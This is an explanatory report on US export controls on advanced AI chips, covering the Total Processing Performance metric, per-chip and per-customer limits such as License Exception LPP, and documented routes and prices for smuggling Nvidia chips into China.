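# Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips: Limits per Customer, and Enforcement Against Smuggling and Diversion

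## How AI chips are controlled and counted

Export controls on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips are United States regulations that govern who abroad may obtain the processors that train and run large AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, introduced them in October 2022 to keep the chips out of China. At first the rules depended on how powerful a chip was and where it was going. Since January 2025 BIS has also written rules that limit how many chips a customer, a country or a data center may have. It never enforced the earliest of these, and it formally rescinded most of them in a rule issued on November 19, 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the new rule also restricts the rental of computing power to Chinese companies and requires licenses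 for five more countries. A smuggling trade has grown up alongside the rules, and US prosecutors have charged people and companies with taking part in it.

### Why the United States restricts these chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began the controls with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It justified them by saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning, to design and test nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to track its own citizens without regard for human rights. It also cited China's announced plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) shifted the emphasis toward the AI models themselves. The concern was that an army could use frontier models, the most capable of their day, for automatic target recognition, missile guidance and cyber attacks.

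The same chip can be used to train a shopping assistant or a targeting system. China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian research and the defense industry, makes it even harder for sellers to tell civilian customers from military ones. This is partly why the controls cover the whole country and not only a list of military buyers.

Industry objected from the start. One member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, some of them Chinese, would replace American ones. BIS said it shared the concern about acting alone and would keep the controls as narrow as it could, but it did not withdraw them. Other commenters wanted longer notice before new rules took effect. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

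### Measuring a chip: Total Processing Performance

To restrict powerful chips, BIS needed a measure of power that would work for any design. The one it settled on in 2023 is Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions, that a chip can perform per second. Each computation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and AI models consist largely of this step. Manufacturers count it as two operations in their data sheets, so the 2 in the formula converts MacTOPS into the figure they print. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. A chip can typically perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying by the bit length offsets this difference. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security, 600 trillion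 operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800 TPP. If a chip has several processing units, their TPPs add up, and if different bit lengths give different results, the highest one counts.

Nvidia's H100, the chip most often used for comparison, performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that by 8 gives roughly 15,800 TPP. The 16-bit calculation (about 989 trillion operations, times 16) gives almost the same result. Nvidia also advertises an 8-bit figure twice as high, but BIS doesn't count it because it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data.

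TPP can be added across chips, so it can measure a large stock of chips as well as a single one. Dividing the total by 15,800 converts it to H100-equivalents, which are easier to picture. The January 2025 License Exception LPP would have allowed each customer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s. The November 2026 rule on rented computing power begins to apply at 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s.

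### Limits on the power of each chip

The October 2022 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created two entries in the US list of controlled goods, 3A090 for the chips and 4A090 for computers, circuit boards and other components that contain them. A chip fell under 3A090 if its processing power was at least 4,800 (BIS then wrote the same measure as "bits x TOPS") and it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Sending such a chip to China required a license, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial.

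The condition on data exchange left an opening. Nvidia brought out versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, with slower links and much the same processing power. In October 2023 BIS acknowledged that some chips outside its limits were nearly as good for training AI models as those inside, and it dropped the link-speed condition. Since then a chip has fallen under 3A090.a, the category for the most powerful processors, if it has either

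- a TPP of 4,800 or more, or
- a TPP of 1,600 or more and a "performance density" of 5.92 or more.

Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters, counting only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors. BIS added it because a buyer could otherwise combine many small chips, each under the limit, to match the power of a chip above it. A second category, 3A090.b, covers weaker data-center chips, which have either a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers are exempt from both categories if their TPP is below 4,800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) repeats the same figures for 3A090.a and 3A090.b.

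Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, shows how closely a manufacturer can design to such numbers.

| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit operations per second (trillions) | 1,979 | 296 |
| TPP | 15,832 | 2,368 |
| Silicon area (square millimeters) | 814 | 814 |
| Performance density | 19.4 | 2.9 |
| Memory bandwidth (terabytes per second) | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 0.15 |

The H20's TPP is 32 points below the 2,400 threshold, and its density of 2.9 is below the alternative limit of 3.2. It therefore fell outside 3A090, and at first Nvidia could sell it in China without a license. The table also shows that TPP doesn't account for memory bandwidth. Almost seven H20s equal one H100 by TPP, yet the H20 moves data to and from its memory faster. Memory is often the bottleneck when running a finished model, so for that work an H20 is equivalent to considerably more than 0.15 of an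 H100. Totals in H100-equivalents can therefore understate the capacity that H20s provide.

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule limited how many chips a customer could buy. A buyer in Shanghai needed a license whether it wanted one H100 or ten thousand. Nvidia could sell Chinese customers as many H20s as they wanted, because that chip fell below the thresholds. Quantity was also unrestricted in much of the rest of the world. Under the 2023 rule, for example, a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy thousands of H100s without a license. The performance density measure came closest to addressing quantity, but it worked by tightening the limit on each chip.

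### The legal vocabulary

A license is permission from BIS for a particular transaction. The exporter applies, and officials decide under a stated policy. A "presumption of denial" means that they will refuse unless there is an unusual reason to approve, and a "presumption of approval" means the reverse. In "case-by-case" review, officials start with no presumption either way. A license exception lets the exporter ship without applying for a license, provided the transaction meets the stated conditions. The 2023 rule, for example, created one for the weaker data-center chips and for powerful chips not meant for data centers, but a seller shipping to China had to notify BIS 25 days in advance, and BIS could refuse.

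Lists called country groups determine which destinations require an export license. Country Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. The same treatment applies to Macau, which is listed separately. The 2023 rule extended the license requirement to groups D:1 and D:4, except for close US partners, because BIS feared that chips would pass through countries in those groups. The rule presumed approval for most buyers in the added countries.

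US export controls still apply to goods after they leave the country. An export is a shipment out of the United States. A reexport is a shipment from one foreign country to another, such as from Singapore to China. An in-country transfer is a change of user or use within one foreign country, as when a firm in Kuala Lumpur sells its servers to another firm there. All three can require a license. The sale of a chip that has never been in the United States can also require one, because the "foreign direct product" rule extends US jurisdiction to chips made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Without that rule, the controls would not cover many of the chips they target, because Nvidia has its most advanced processors made in Taiwan.

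The ultimate consignee is the party abroad named in the paperwork as the final recipient, as opposed to a freight company or other middleman. A limit per customer is counted by ultimate consignee, but a data center often houses machines that belong to someone else, so it can be unclear whether the consignee is the data center's operator or the machines' owner. In one of its license exceptions of January 2025, BIS defined the ultimate consignee as the entity that owns the chips. The text is preserved as *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation.

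Since November 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. A sale to the Singapore subsidiary of a Beijing company therefore needs a license. BIS introduced this headquarters test after reports that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries, and it wanted to stop them from setting up data centers abroad to train models. BIS restated the requirement in a 2026 guidance document, according to *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, a notice from the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

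As written in 2023, the headquarters test applied only when the exporter had "knowledge" of who the customer was. In export law, knowledge includes both certainty and awareness that something is highly probable, and officials may infer that awareness from a person's decision to disregard the facts or avoid learning them. A seller who suspects that a new company in Singapore is a front for a Chinese one and deliberately doesn't ask has knowledge, while a seller who made proper inquiries and was convincingly lied to may not. BIS publishes a list of "red flags", warning signs that an exporter must resolve before going ahead, and many disputes over diverted chips depend mainly on which of these the seller saw.

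### Three kinds of quantity limit

A rule can limit purchases over a period, holdings at any one time, or sales to one group as a share of sales to another.

An annual purchase limit slows a customer's accumulation of chips but does not cap the total it can own. If a rule lets each customer buy 16 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,000 H100s, a company can take delivery of 1,000 in December and another 1,000 in January, and may own 5,000 after five years without breaking the rule. License Exception LPP set this type of limit. It applied to each ultimate consignee and, as the National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025) notes, covered purchases from all sellers combined, so a seller could not tell from its own records alone whether a customer had reached the limit.

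Now suppose the 16 million TPP is a ceiling on what the company may have installed. Once it owns 1,000 H100s, it can't buy more until it gets rid of some, and if it replaces them with chips four times as powerful, it may keep only 250. Checking this limit requires knowing which chips are still installed, and so keeping track of those that have broken down or been sold. In January 2025 BIS planned such ceilings for certain data-center companies, rising every quarter until 2027. The November 2026 rule sets a similar limit on computing power in use, but it applies to what an operator supplies to particular customers rather than what the operator owns.

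A share limit caps a manufacturer's sales of a chip to one market at a fraction of its sales in another. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted one in January 2026 in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, published in the Federal Register. Under this condition, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of those to customers in the United States. If American customers buy 40,000 units of a chip, up to 20,000 may be shipped to China and Macau, and if American demand doubles, so does the allowance. The limit therefore can't be stated as a number of chips in advance, and it doesn't stop one Chinese buyer from taking the entire amount.

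### Smuggling, other diversion and remote access

Diversion means sending a lawfully sold chip to a user, a use or a place that the rules forbid. Smuggling is diversion in which the chips physically enter a forbidden country, for instance when a trading company in Singapore buys servers for its own stated use and ships them to Shenzhen. Diversion can also happen without the chips crossing a border. If the trading company instead hands the servers to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Singapore, they have reached a customer that needed a license.

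With remote access, a Chinese company rents time on chips over a network and trains its model in, say, a Malaysian data center, while the chips stay with their owner. The shipping documents may all be accurate, and an inspector who counts the machines will find them all present. This arrangement was awkward to regulate because export rules concern the movement of goods. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) noted reports of Chinese companies using data centers abroad and asked cloud providers to comment on possible further rules. In November 2026 it restricted the supply of chips to data centers that rent out computing power in this way. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the purpose as aligning protections on remote access with those on physical shipments. How far the older rules already covered such rentals is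 in dispute, and Morrison Foerster call the agency's account of the matter "contestable".

### Who enforces the rules

BIS both writes and enforces the rules, with a small staff for the size of the trade. Special agents in its Office of Export Enforcement investigate suspected violations, and officers posted abroad carry out end-use checks, which are visits to confirm that exported goods are at the location given in the paperwork. Homeland Security Investigations and the FBI also investigate cases, and customs officers can hold a shipment at the port. BIS can fine a company, bar it from dealing in American exports, or add a foreign firm to the Entity List, which means exporters need a license to supply it with specified goods. The Justice Department prosecutes criminal cases and must prove that the defendant broke the law willfully.

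Most of this work begins after the chips are sold, when the controls are weakest. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a survey of technical means for overseeing AI hardware, points out that the chip controls assume several abilities they do not provide: verifying who uses a chip after its sale, detecting diversion through third countries, and keeping restricted parties from renting equivalent computing power in the cloud.

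## 2022 to 2024: how smuggling routes into China developed

Chips smuggled into China have usually been sold first in a transaction that looked lawful. The buyer was a company in a country to which the chips could be exported without a license, and the documents listed that country as the destination. Whether anyone could have noticed the deception depends on how Nvidia's chips get from the factory to the data center.

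### The supply chain and its blind spots

Nvidia has 80 to 95% of the AI chip market, according to Grunewald and Fist (2025) in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a paper for the think tank Center for a New American Security. All the evidence of AI chip smuggling they had found involved Nvidia's products.

Nvidia designs its chips, has them made in Taiwan, and sells them to server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, which typically build eight chips into one machine. The server maker sells the machine to the company that will run it, or to a distributor, which may sell it on to a smaller reseller. The official part of this network is small. *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* (Harithas, 2024) counted five official distributors, three authorized server makers and ten authorized resellers in Japan, where Nvidia has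 its largest sales presence in the Asia-Pacific region. The unofficial dealers who buy from such firms are much harder to count.

Nvidia knows the first buyers of its chips, because they are server makers it regularly works with. It often knows the intended user of a large order too, because the buyer, the server maker and Nvidia tend to negotiate such orders together. It knows much less about small orders. A reseller can order twenty servers from a distributor and sell them one at a time, and the distributor may never learn the customers' names. Large distributors screen buyers with software that traces company ownership and payments. Harithas reports that small resellers often can't afford this software and lack trained staff. Even the best software can fail if a shell company supplies false records.

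Chips become even harder to track after delivery. Nvidia's spokesman told Swanson and Fu, for their August 2024 New York Times report *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans*, that "we cannot track products after they are sold." BIS also had no general register of where the chips were. Grunewald and Fist proposed that owners notify the agency whenever more than 100 controlled items changed location or owner abroad within three months. Without such a notice, the data-center operator may be the only party that knows where the machines are, and the operator may be involved in the smuggling.

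The law gives sellers limited reason to look harder for smuggling. Because only willful violations are crimes, a company that does the required checks and learns nothing is safer than one that investigates further and finds a problem. BIS can impose civil penalties without proof of knowledge, but Grunewald and Fist describe it as reportedly reluctant to do so. Nvidia has said that illicit trade is a burden on its business, which makes some sense because widespread smuggling could lead BIS to extend its ban to countries where Nvidia now sells freely. Some chip companies have voluntarily forbidden resale in their contracts or audited their distributors. Grunewald and Fist expect these measures to help only modestly, because most smuggling probably happens after the distributors have sold the chips.

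### From small lots to whole servers

In the first year of the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to smuggle chips because they could still buy Nvidia's A800 and H800 lawfully. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China exceeded $9 billion in the twelve months to October 31, 2023, according to *DeepSeek*, Allen's (2025) written testimony to a House committee. Allen knew of no public evidence of large-scale smuggling from that period. Reporters did find batches of a few dozen chips, mostly older A100s, but these were weak evidence of smuggling because a Chinese owner could have bought an A100 lawfully before October 2022 and resold it.

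BIS banned the A800 and H800 in October 2023. Industry sources told Allen that large operations were smuggling H100s into China by early 2024. An H100 in China is better evidence of smuggling than an A100, because Chinese firms never had a chance to stockpile H100s lawfully. Nvidia launched the chip in March 2023, when the controls were already in force. The timing suggests that the tighter rule increased smuggling, but AI companies everywhere were also planning much larger data centers by then, so demand would have risen anyway.

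Several American news organizations investigated chip smuggling in the summer of 2024. According to Semafor's summary, The Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors openly advertising what they said were restricted Nvidia products, which buyers could usually get within weeks. The Journal verified 25 of the sellers.

Swanson and Fu visited a half-mile-long electronics market in Shenzhen. One vendor offered delivery in two weeks, and another described single orders of 200 to 300 chips. The owner of a third business told them about a recent shipment of servers from Hong Kong to the mainland that contained more than 2,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips. He showed them photographs, and messages in which he and his supplier arranged the April delivery for $103 million.

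Some of the buyers were public bodies. The Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), a Washington nonprofit that worked with the Times, reviewed more than 100,000 Chinese procurement documents. It found that buyers of restricted chips included organizations that BIS had put on the Entity List for supporting China's military modernization, as well as large state-affiliated universities and laboratories. A procurement notice doesn't prove that the chips arrived, but it is more reliable than a dealer's claims, since dealers have reason to exaggerate their stock.

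The Information's *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry*, also published in August 2024, revealed the largest deals. Allen told Congress that its journalists had interviewed participants in eight distinct smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of completed H100 transactions worth more than $100 million. By that account, the eight networks together had sold at least $800 million worth. Grunewald and Fist describe the same reporting more cautiously, as interviews with eight smugglers, several Nvidia employees and authorized distributors, together with a review of procurement documents. Two smugglers who work together could be describing the same transaction, so the $800 million total may count some deals twice.

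### The CSIS account in four stages

In April 2024, before these investigations appeared, Harithas published his study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. He had little direct evidence, so he reasoned from the weak points of the supply chain and from other kinds of contraband. He divides the smuggler's route into four stages and identifies 11 potential tactics.

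| Stage | Tactics | Examples in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Front, shell and shelf companies; surplus stock from small dealers | Electronics for Russia, allegedly bought through a shell company in Cyprus |
| Evasion of customs | Bribery; human carriers; chips hidden in ordinary goods; chips hidden in electronics; disassembly | A man at the Macau border with 239 computer processors strapped to his body; circuits under wood pulp in Hong Kong |
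| Port exit | Small private couriers; secret additions to other people's containers; submersible vessels | Cocaine shipments |
| Transshipment | Passage through several countries in turn | An invented journey |

A shell company exists mainly on paper, while a front company may do some real business to hide its purpose. A shelf company has sat dormant since its registration long ago, so it looks established when a smuggler starts using it. Transshipment means unloading goods in one country and sending them on to another, which is also a normal part of lawful trade.

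None of the examples involves a data-center AI chip, and some of the tactics are unlikely to matter. Disassembly ruins a chip, so it could only help someone who wants to study the design. The submersibles come from the drug trade. Reporting from 2024 better supports the first and last stages, because the deals journalists described involved both front companies and third countries.

Harithas also argues that each added step sharply improves a smuggler's odds, which is doubtful as a matter of probability. If a shipment crossed five borders, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery, it would get through only 59% of the time. Harithas concedes that one badly forged document can expose a whole operation. The extra steps do help smugglers by scattering the records. An investigator who finds a server in Shenzhen may need shipping papers from several countries, whose customs services have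 traditionally cared more about taxing imports than about checking exports.

The study therefore recommends stopping chips before they leave the first port, through certified sellers and preapproved logistics companies. Grunewald and Fist also want better screening, but they add measures to track chips after the sale, when a front company has already passed the seller's checks.

### The main routes and the evidence for them

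The best-documented route runs through a front or shell company in a third country. In the case The Information described, an electric appliance company in eastern China wanted 300 servers with eight H100s each, or 2,400 chips, for $120 million. A broker in Malaysia arranged for it to set up a shell company there with no visible link to its parent. The broker also helped with a business website and an email address, and rented space in a Malaysian data center to house the servers in case Nvidia's staff came to inspect them. The chips went to China some weeks later. The headquarters test covered this kind of sale, but a seller can apply it only if it knows who the parent is.

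A smuggler can set up a shell company online within hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it did. Front companies can also be based outside Asia. Fortune (2026) describes an alleged front company in Florida that shipped chips through Thailand and Malaysia from October 2024.

C4ADS (2026) used trade data to identify 50 smaller shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, an average of $268,000 each, which is less than the black-market price of one eight-chip server in 2024. Trade data depend on what shippers declare, so such a search can easily miss chips declared as something else.

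Smugglers can use false end-user papers without involving a foreign company. In October 2024, a buyer told Lenovo's compliance team that 60 H100 baseboards were for a user in the United States, when the real customer was in Shenzhen, according to court documents cited by The Wire China. Each baseboard is a circuit board that connects up to eight chips. A courier took the baseboards to New York, then flew them to Singapore and then Hong Kong. The lie removed the main reason for scrutiny, since a sale to an ordinary American customer requires no export license.

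Mislabeling helps smugglers get chips through customs because officers choose what to open largely by what the shipper has declared, including a six-digit code for the type of goods. Chinese chip sellers told reporters that they relabeled shipments as tea or toys. In June 2023 Hong Kong customs officers X-rayed 15 containers of supposed wood pulp and found integrated circuits worth $153.4 million underneath. Harithas calculates that 609 H100s would fit into one small freight box. But the largest deals that reporters found in 2024 were for complete servers, which are far bulkier. Merchants in Malaysia, Japan and Indonesia often shipped servers or processors to Hong Kong and then brought them across the border to Shenzhen, according to Financial Times reporting that Grunewald and Fist quote.

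Some smugglers carry chips by hand. The Wall Street Journal found a Chinese student who was paid $600 to take six Nvidia chips, each worth tens of thousands of dollars, through Singapore customs. At six chips a trip, the $103 million shipment from Hong Kong would have needed more than 330 trips, so the method suits small buyers. A Singapore broker in the same investigation kept orders small to avoid attention, which also suits such buyers. Tom's Hardware's *Underground network smuggles Nvidia's AI GPUs into China despite US sanctions* describes the result as a steady but limited supply. It was enough for a startup or a research institute, but not for a large technology company.

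Resale of surplus and used equipment is harder to document. Harithas doubted that dealers would have spare H100s while the chips were scarce, and thought surpluses more likely among the gaming chips and weaker data-center chips that BIS had added to the controls in October 2023. Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 57 listings for restricted servers and 75 for single cards. They take the listings as a sign that smuggled chips are available in informal and secondhand markets, but some were probably fake or for counterfeit goods. It is also rarely clear from a listing whether a server is new or has already run in a data center abroad.

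In the remaining route, an overseas data center receives the chips, installs them and later passes them on. *AI Chip Smuggling into China*, an October 2023 study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, expected smugglers to use either many small shell companies or a few cloud providers set up as fronts. A working cloud provider has its own customers, so it can order thousands of chips without looking suspicious. More recently, unnamed sources of The Information alleged that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used chips from Nvidia's newer Blackwell series that had first been installed in data centers in countries where their sale was legal. According to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025), the servers were dismantled and shipped to China only after companies developing server equipment had inspected them, so the inspectors would have found every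 server in place.

### Copied serial numbers

The first broad wave of inspections showed that smugglers could easily mislead inspectors. In December 2024 The Information reported that the Commerce Department had asked Nvidia to find out how its products had ended up in China over the previous year. According to The Edge Malaysia's account of the report, Nvidia then asked Supermicro and Dell to spot-check their customers in Southeast Asia. Five people involved in smuggling said they had so far evaded detection during Supermicro's inspections.

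Allen described to Congress a method that some smugglers used to deceive inspectors. When they heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other servers they could get, so that the labels would match the sales records. The method depended on advance notice and on inspectors relying on labels that anyone can copy. How often it succeeded is unknown, since smugglers who had been caught would be less likely to tell a reporter about it.

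### Prices and incentives

A smuggler earns the difference between the lawful price and what a Chinese buyer will pay. Harithas gave the hypothetical example of an H100 that cost $40,000 and sold for three times as much. Journalists reported much lower prices, but these come from different sellers and cover different equipment, so they give only a rough picture.

| Reported | Goods | Price | Per chip | Source |
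|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | Server with eight high-end chips | about $300,000 | about $37,500 | Semafor |
| August 2024 | Servers with more than 2,000 advanced chips | $103 million | about $50,000 | Swanson and Fu |
| August 2024 | 300 servers with eight H100s each | $120 million | $50,000 | The Information |
| July 2025, for mid-May | Rack of eight B200s | over 4 million yuan | over $69,000 | Financial Times |
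| July 2025 | Rack of eight B200s | 3 to 3.5 million yuan | $52,000 to $61,000 | Financial Times |

The price per chip includes a share of the server's price, and the dollar figures for 2025 use an exchange rate of 7.2 yuan to the dollar. The B200 is a Blackwell chip, considerably more powerful than the H100. The Financial Times' *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls* (2025) called it the most sought-after chip on the Chinese black market. The B200's price fell by at least an eighth in about two months.

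Premiums had also shrunk in mid-2024, as supply grew and buyers panicked less. Grunewald and Fist concluded that smuggled chips did not cost substantially more than chips bought legally in the United States. In May 2025, an industry executive cited in The Economist's *How China is still getting its hands on Nvidia's gear* put the markup through intermediaries at 30 to 50%. Markups of this size suggest that buyers could find smuggled chips without great difficulty, but they are weak evidence of how many were smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025.

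If a $120 million sale included a moderate markup of 30 to 50%, the intermediaries would have about $28 million to $40 million to share before expenses. By comparison, BIS's entire budget for export enforcement in 2024 was $55 million. The buyer runs little legal risk at home because China does not treat such sales as illegal. American prosecutors can threaten the people who handle the chips in the United States or in a cooperative country, but they can rarely reach the customer in Shenzhen.

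Buyers turn to smuggled chips because the legal alternatives are worse. Grunewald and Fist estimated that in mid-2025 the best banned chip was about seven times as powerful for training AI models as the best chip Nvidia could legally export to China, and two to three times as powerful as the best Chinese chip. Nvidia's software is also more mature than that of its Chinese competitors. Of 22 notable models that Chinese organizations had developed on their own by 2025 and whose training hardware was known, only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

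Demand for smuggled chips also depends on what Chinese companies can buy openly. Distributors began selling B200s to suppliers of Chinese data centers in May 2025, shortly after the United States moved to stop sales of the weaker H20. China's own restrictions could have a similar effect, since Beijing has pressed companies to choose domestic chips even over some Nvidia chips that US rules would let them buy. Companies that can get enough Huawei chips may stop looking for Nvidia's, but those that can't have lost a lawful source and may turn to smugglers.

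Huawei's limited output makes the first outcome difficult for many of them. In testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate that the company would produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, compared with about 6.9 million for American producers. Leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly called limited access to advanced chips a major constraint. C4ADS found that Chinese universities and research institutes were still acquiring restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026, despite official pressure.

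## January 2025: a yearly limit on chips per customer

Smugglers in 2023 and 2024 relied on countries where a company with no visible Chinese parent could buy AI chips without US approval. In the last days of the Biden administration, in January 2025, the US extended the license requirement for advanced AI chips to the whole world. It also created License Exception LPP ("Low Processing Performance"), which let each customer buy 26.9 million TPP of chips, or about 1,700 H100s, per calendar year without a license. A smuggler who wanted more would have had to apply for a license or pretend to be several customers.

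### Why BIS exempted small purchases

The exception was part of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS already restricted even small numbers of advanced chips going to China, and it was now also concerned about large numbers going anywhere else. Developers train the most advanced AI models on clusters of thousands of chips working together, so BIS reasoned that it could influence who trained such models by controlling who assembled large clusters. Officials would also learn from a worldwide requirement where the chips were going, and could examine suspicious sales.

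Most foreign buyers want far fewer chips than a frontier developer does. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the Low Processing Performance (LPP) license exception so that their purchases could continue without a license, as long as the exporter gave notice. BIS judged that these amounts posed no significant risk to national security and described them as "well below the amount necessary to train the most advanced AI models". It also presented the rule's exceptions as a way to share the benefits of AI broadly.

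BIS seems to have set the limit of 26.9 million TPP by choosing a number of H100s and converting it, although it gave no calculation in the rule. Another limit in the rule, 633 million TPP, is exactly 40,000 times 15,825 TPP, which is about the TPP of one H100. At 15,825 TPP each, 1,700 chips come to 26,902,500 TPP, which rounds to 26.9 million. The White House also gave the equivalent as roughly 1,700 advanced chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). It is unclear why BIS chose 1,700.

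A limit based on frontier training is also a poor safeguard against smuggling. A foreign company with 1,700 H100s can't compete with the leading AI developers, but the same chips could be very useful to a military laboratory in China. BIS's earlier reasoning implies that even a small part of one customer's allowance would matter if it ended up there.

### The terms of section 740.29

The exception has eight paragraphs, set out in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 740.29 License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*.

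| Paragraph | Terms |
|---|---|
| (a) Scope | Exports and reexports of up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, directly to one ultimate consignee; no in-country transfers |
| (b) Goods | Chips under 3A090.a, computers and boards under 4A090.a, and certain goods listed elsewhere that contain equally powerful chips |
| (c) Destinations | Anywhere except Country Group D:5 and Macau; no buyer based there or with an ultimate parent based there |
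| (d) Yearly limit | Deliveries from all exporters and reexporters count together; any number of shipments |
| (e) Prohibited uses | No use or user that other export rules forbid |
| (f) Certificate | The buyer signs a statement before the exporter uses the exception |
| (g) Reports | The exporter sends BIS the certificate within 30 days after shipment, and gives advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP; the buyer tells BIS when it reaches the yearly limit |
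| (h) Definitions | Who counts as the ultimate consignee, and how to add up the TPP |

Because of the word "directly" in paragraph (a), exporters could not use LPP for sales through distributors, as BIS said in its explanation of the rule. *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPE C75* (2025), a notice to companies that file export declarations, repeats this restriction. A freight company could still handle the goods on the way, because paragraph (d) allows for intermediate consignees. But a reseller in Kuala Lumpur could not import servers under LPP and then sell them to local customers, since each sale would be an in-country transfer.

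In 2024 sellers often lost track of their chips when a distributor passed them to a small reseller. The restriction addressed this weakness, because an exporter that sells directly at least learns the name of the company that claims to be the final user. But it would also have affected honest buyers. A university that wants three servers may have no relationship with a server maker and may normally buy from a local dealer, which would have needed a license under the new rule. It is less clear how BIS would have treated a dealer in Singapore that sold to a customer in Jakarta. BIS might have considered the dealer a forbidden distributor, or a reexporter selling directly to the final customer.

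In the certificate, the buyer acknowledges that the goods will come under LPP, promises not to pass them to a forbidden user or use, and certifies that it has not yet received 26.9 million TPP that year. In its explanation, BIS also wanted the buyer to certify that the new order would not take it over the limit, but the model wording in the regulation leaves this out. A customer that has received 26 million TPP and orders another 5 million can therefore truthfully sign the certificate, even though the delivery will bring its total to 31 million and break paragraph (d).

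Section 740.2 of the same rule conflicts more seriously with LPP. It lists the only license exceptions available for sending these chips to most countries in groups D:1 and D:4, which include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS added its two other new exceptions to this list, one of them only for AI models, but left out LPP. Read literally, the rule made LPP unavailable in those countries, although section 740.29 excludes only D:5 countries and Macau. The omission was probably a mistake, because the notice to export filers treated all other countries as eligible.

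### How much computing power the limit allowed

A full allowance of 1,700 H100s would fill about 212 eight-chip servers. At the black-market prices that journalists reported in 2024, the servers would have cost $64 million to $85 million. The limit allowed fewer chips of newer types. A customer could have bought about 750 of Nvidia's B200s in a year, because Nvidia rates each one at about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, or 36,000 TPP.

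LPP had no end date and did not cap a customer's total stock. A company that used its full allowance in 2025, 2026 and 2027 would have received 80.7 million TPP, or 5,100 H100s. The best available comparison is BIS's estimate of cluster sizes. BIS set ceilings for certain data-center companies at the size of a cluster about twelve months behind the one it thought the most advanced models would require.

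| Quantity | TPP (millions) | H100s | B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment that required advance notice | 3.2 | 200 | 90 |
| One customer's allowance for a year | 26.9 | 1,700 | 750 |
| One customer's allowance for three years | 80.7 | 5,100 | 2,240 |
| Cluster a year behind the frontier, early 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 17,600 |
| Cluster a year behind the frontier, late 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | 119,000 |

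The figure for late 2026 is a forecast made in January 2025. If it was roughly right, three full years of LPP purchases would amount to less than 2% of a cluster that was already a generation behind.

Another way to judge the limit is by how long the chips would take to train a large model. In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed to control unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Using 16-bit numbers, 1,700 H100s have a combined theoretical speed of about 1.7 × 10^18 operations per second. Training never keeps every chip fully busy. At 40% of its theoretical speed, the cluster would need about four years and nine months to reach 10^26 operations. With 5,100 chips, it would take about 19 months, and training with 8-bit numbers could roughly halve that time.

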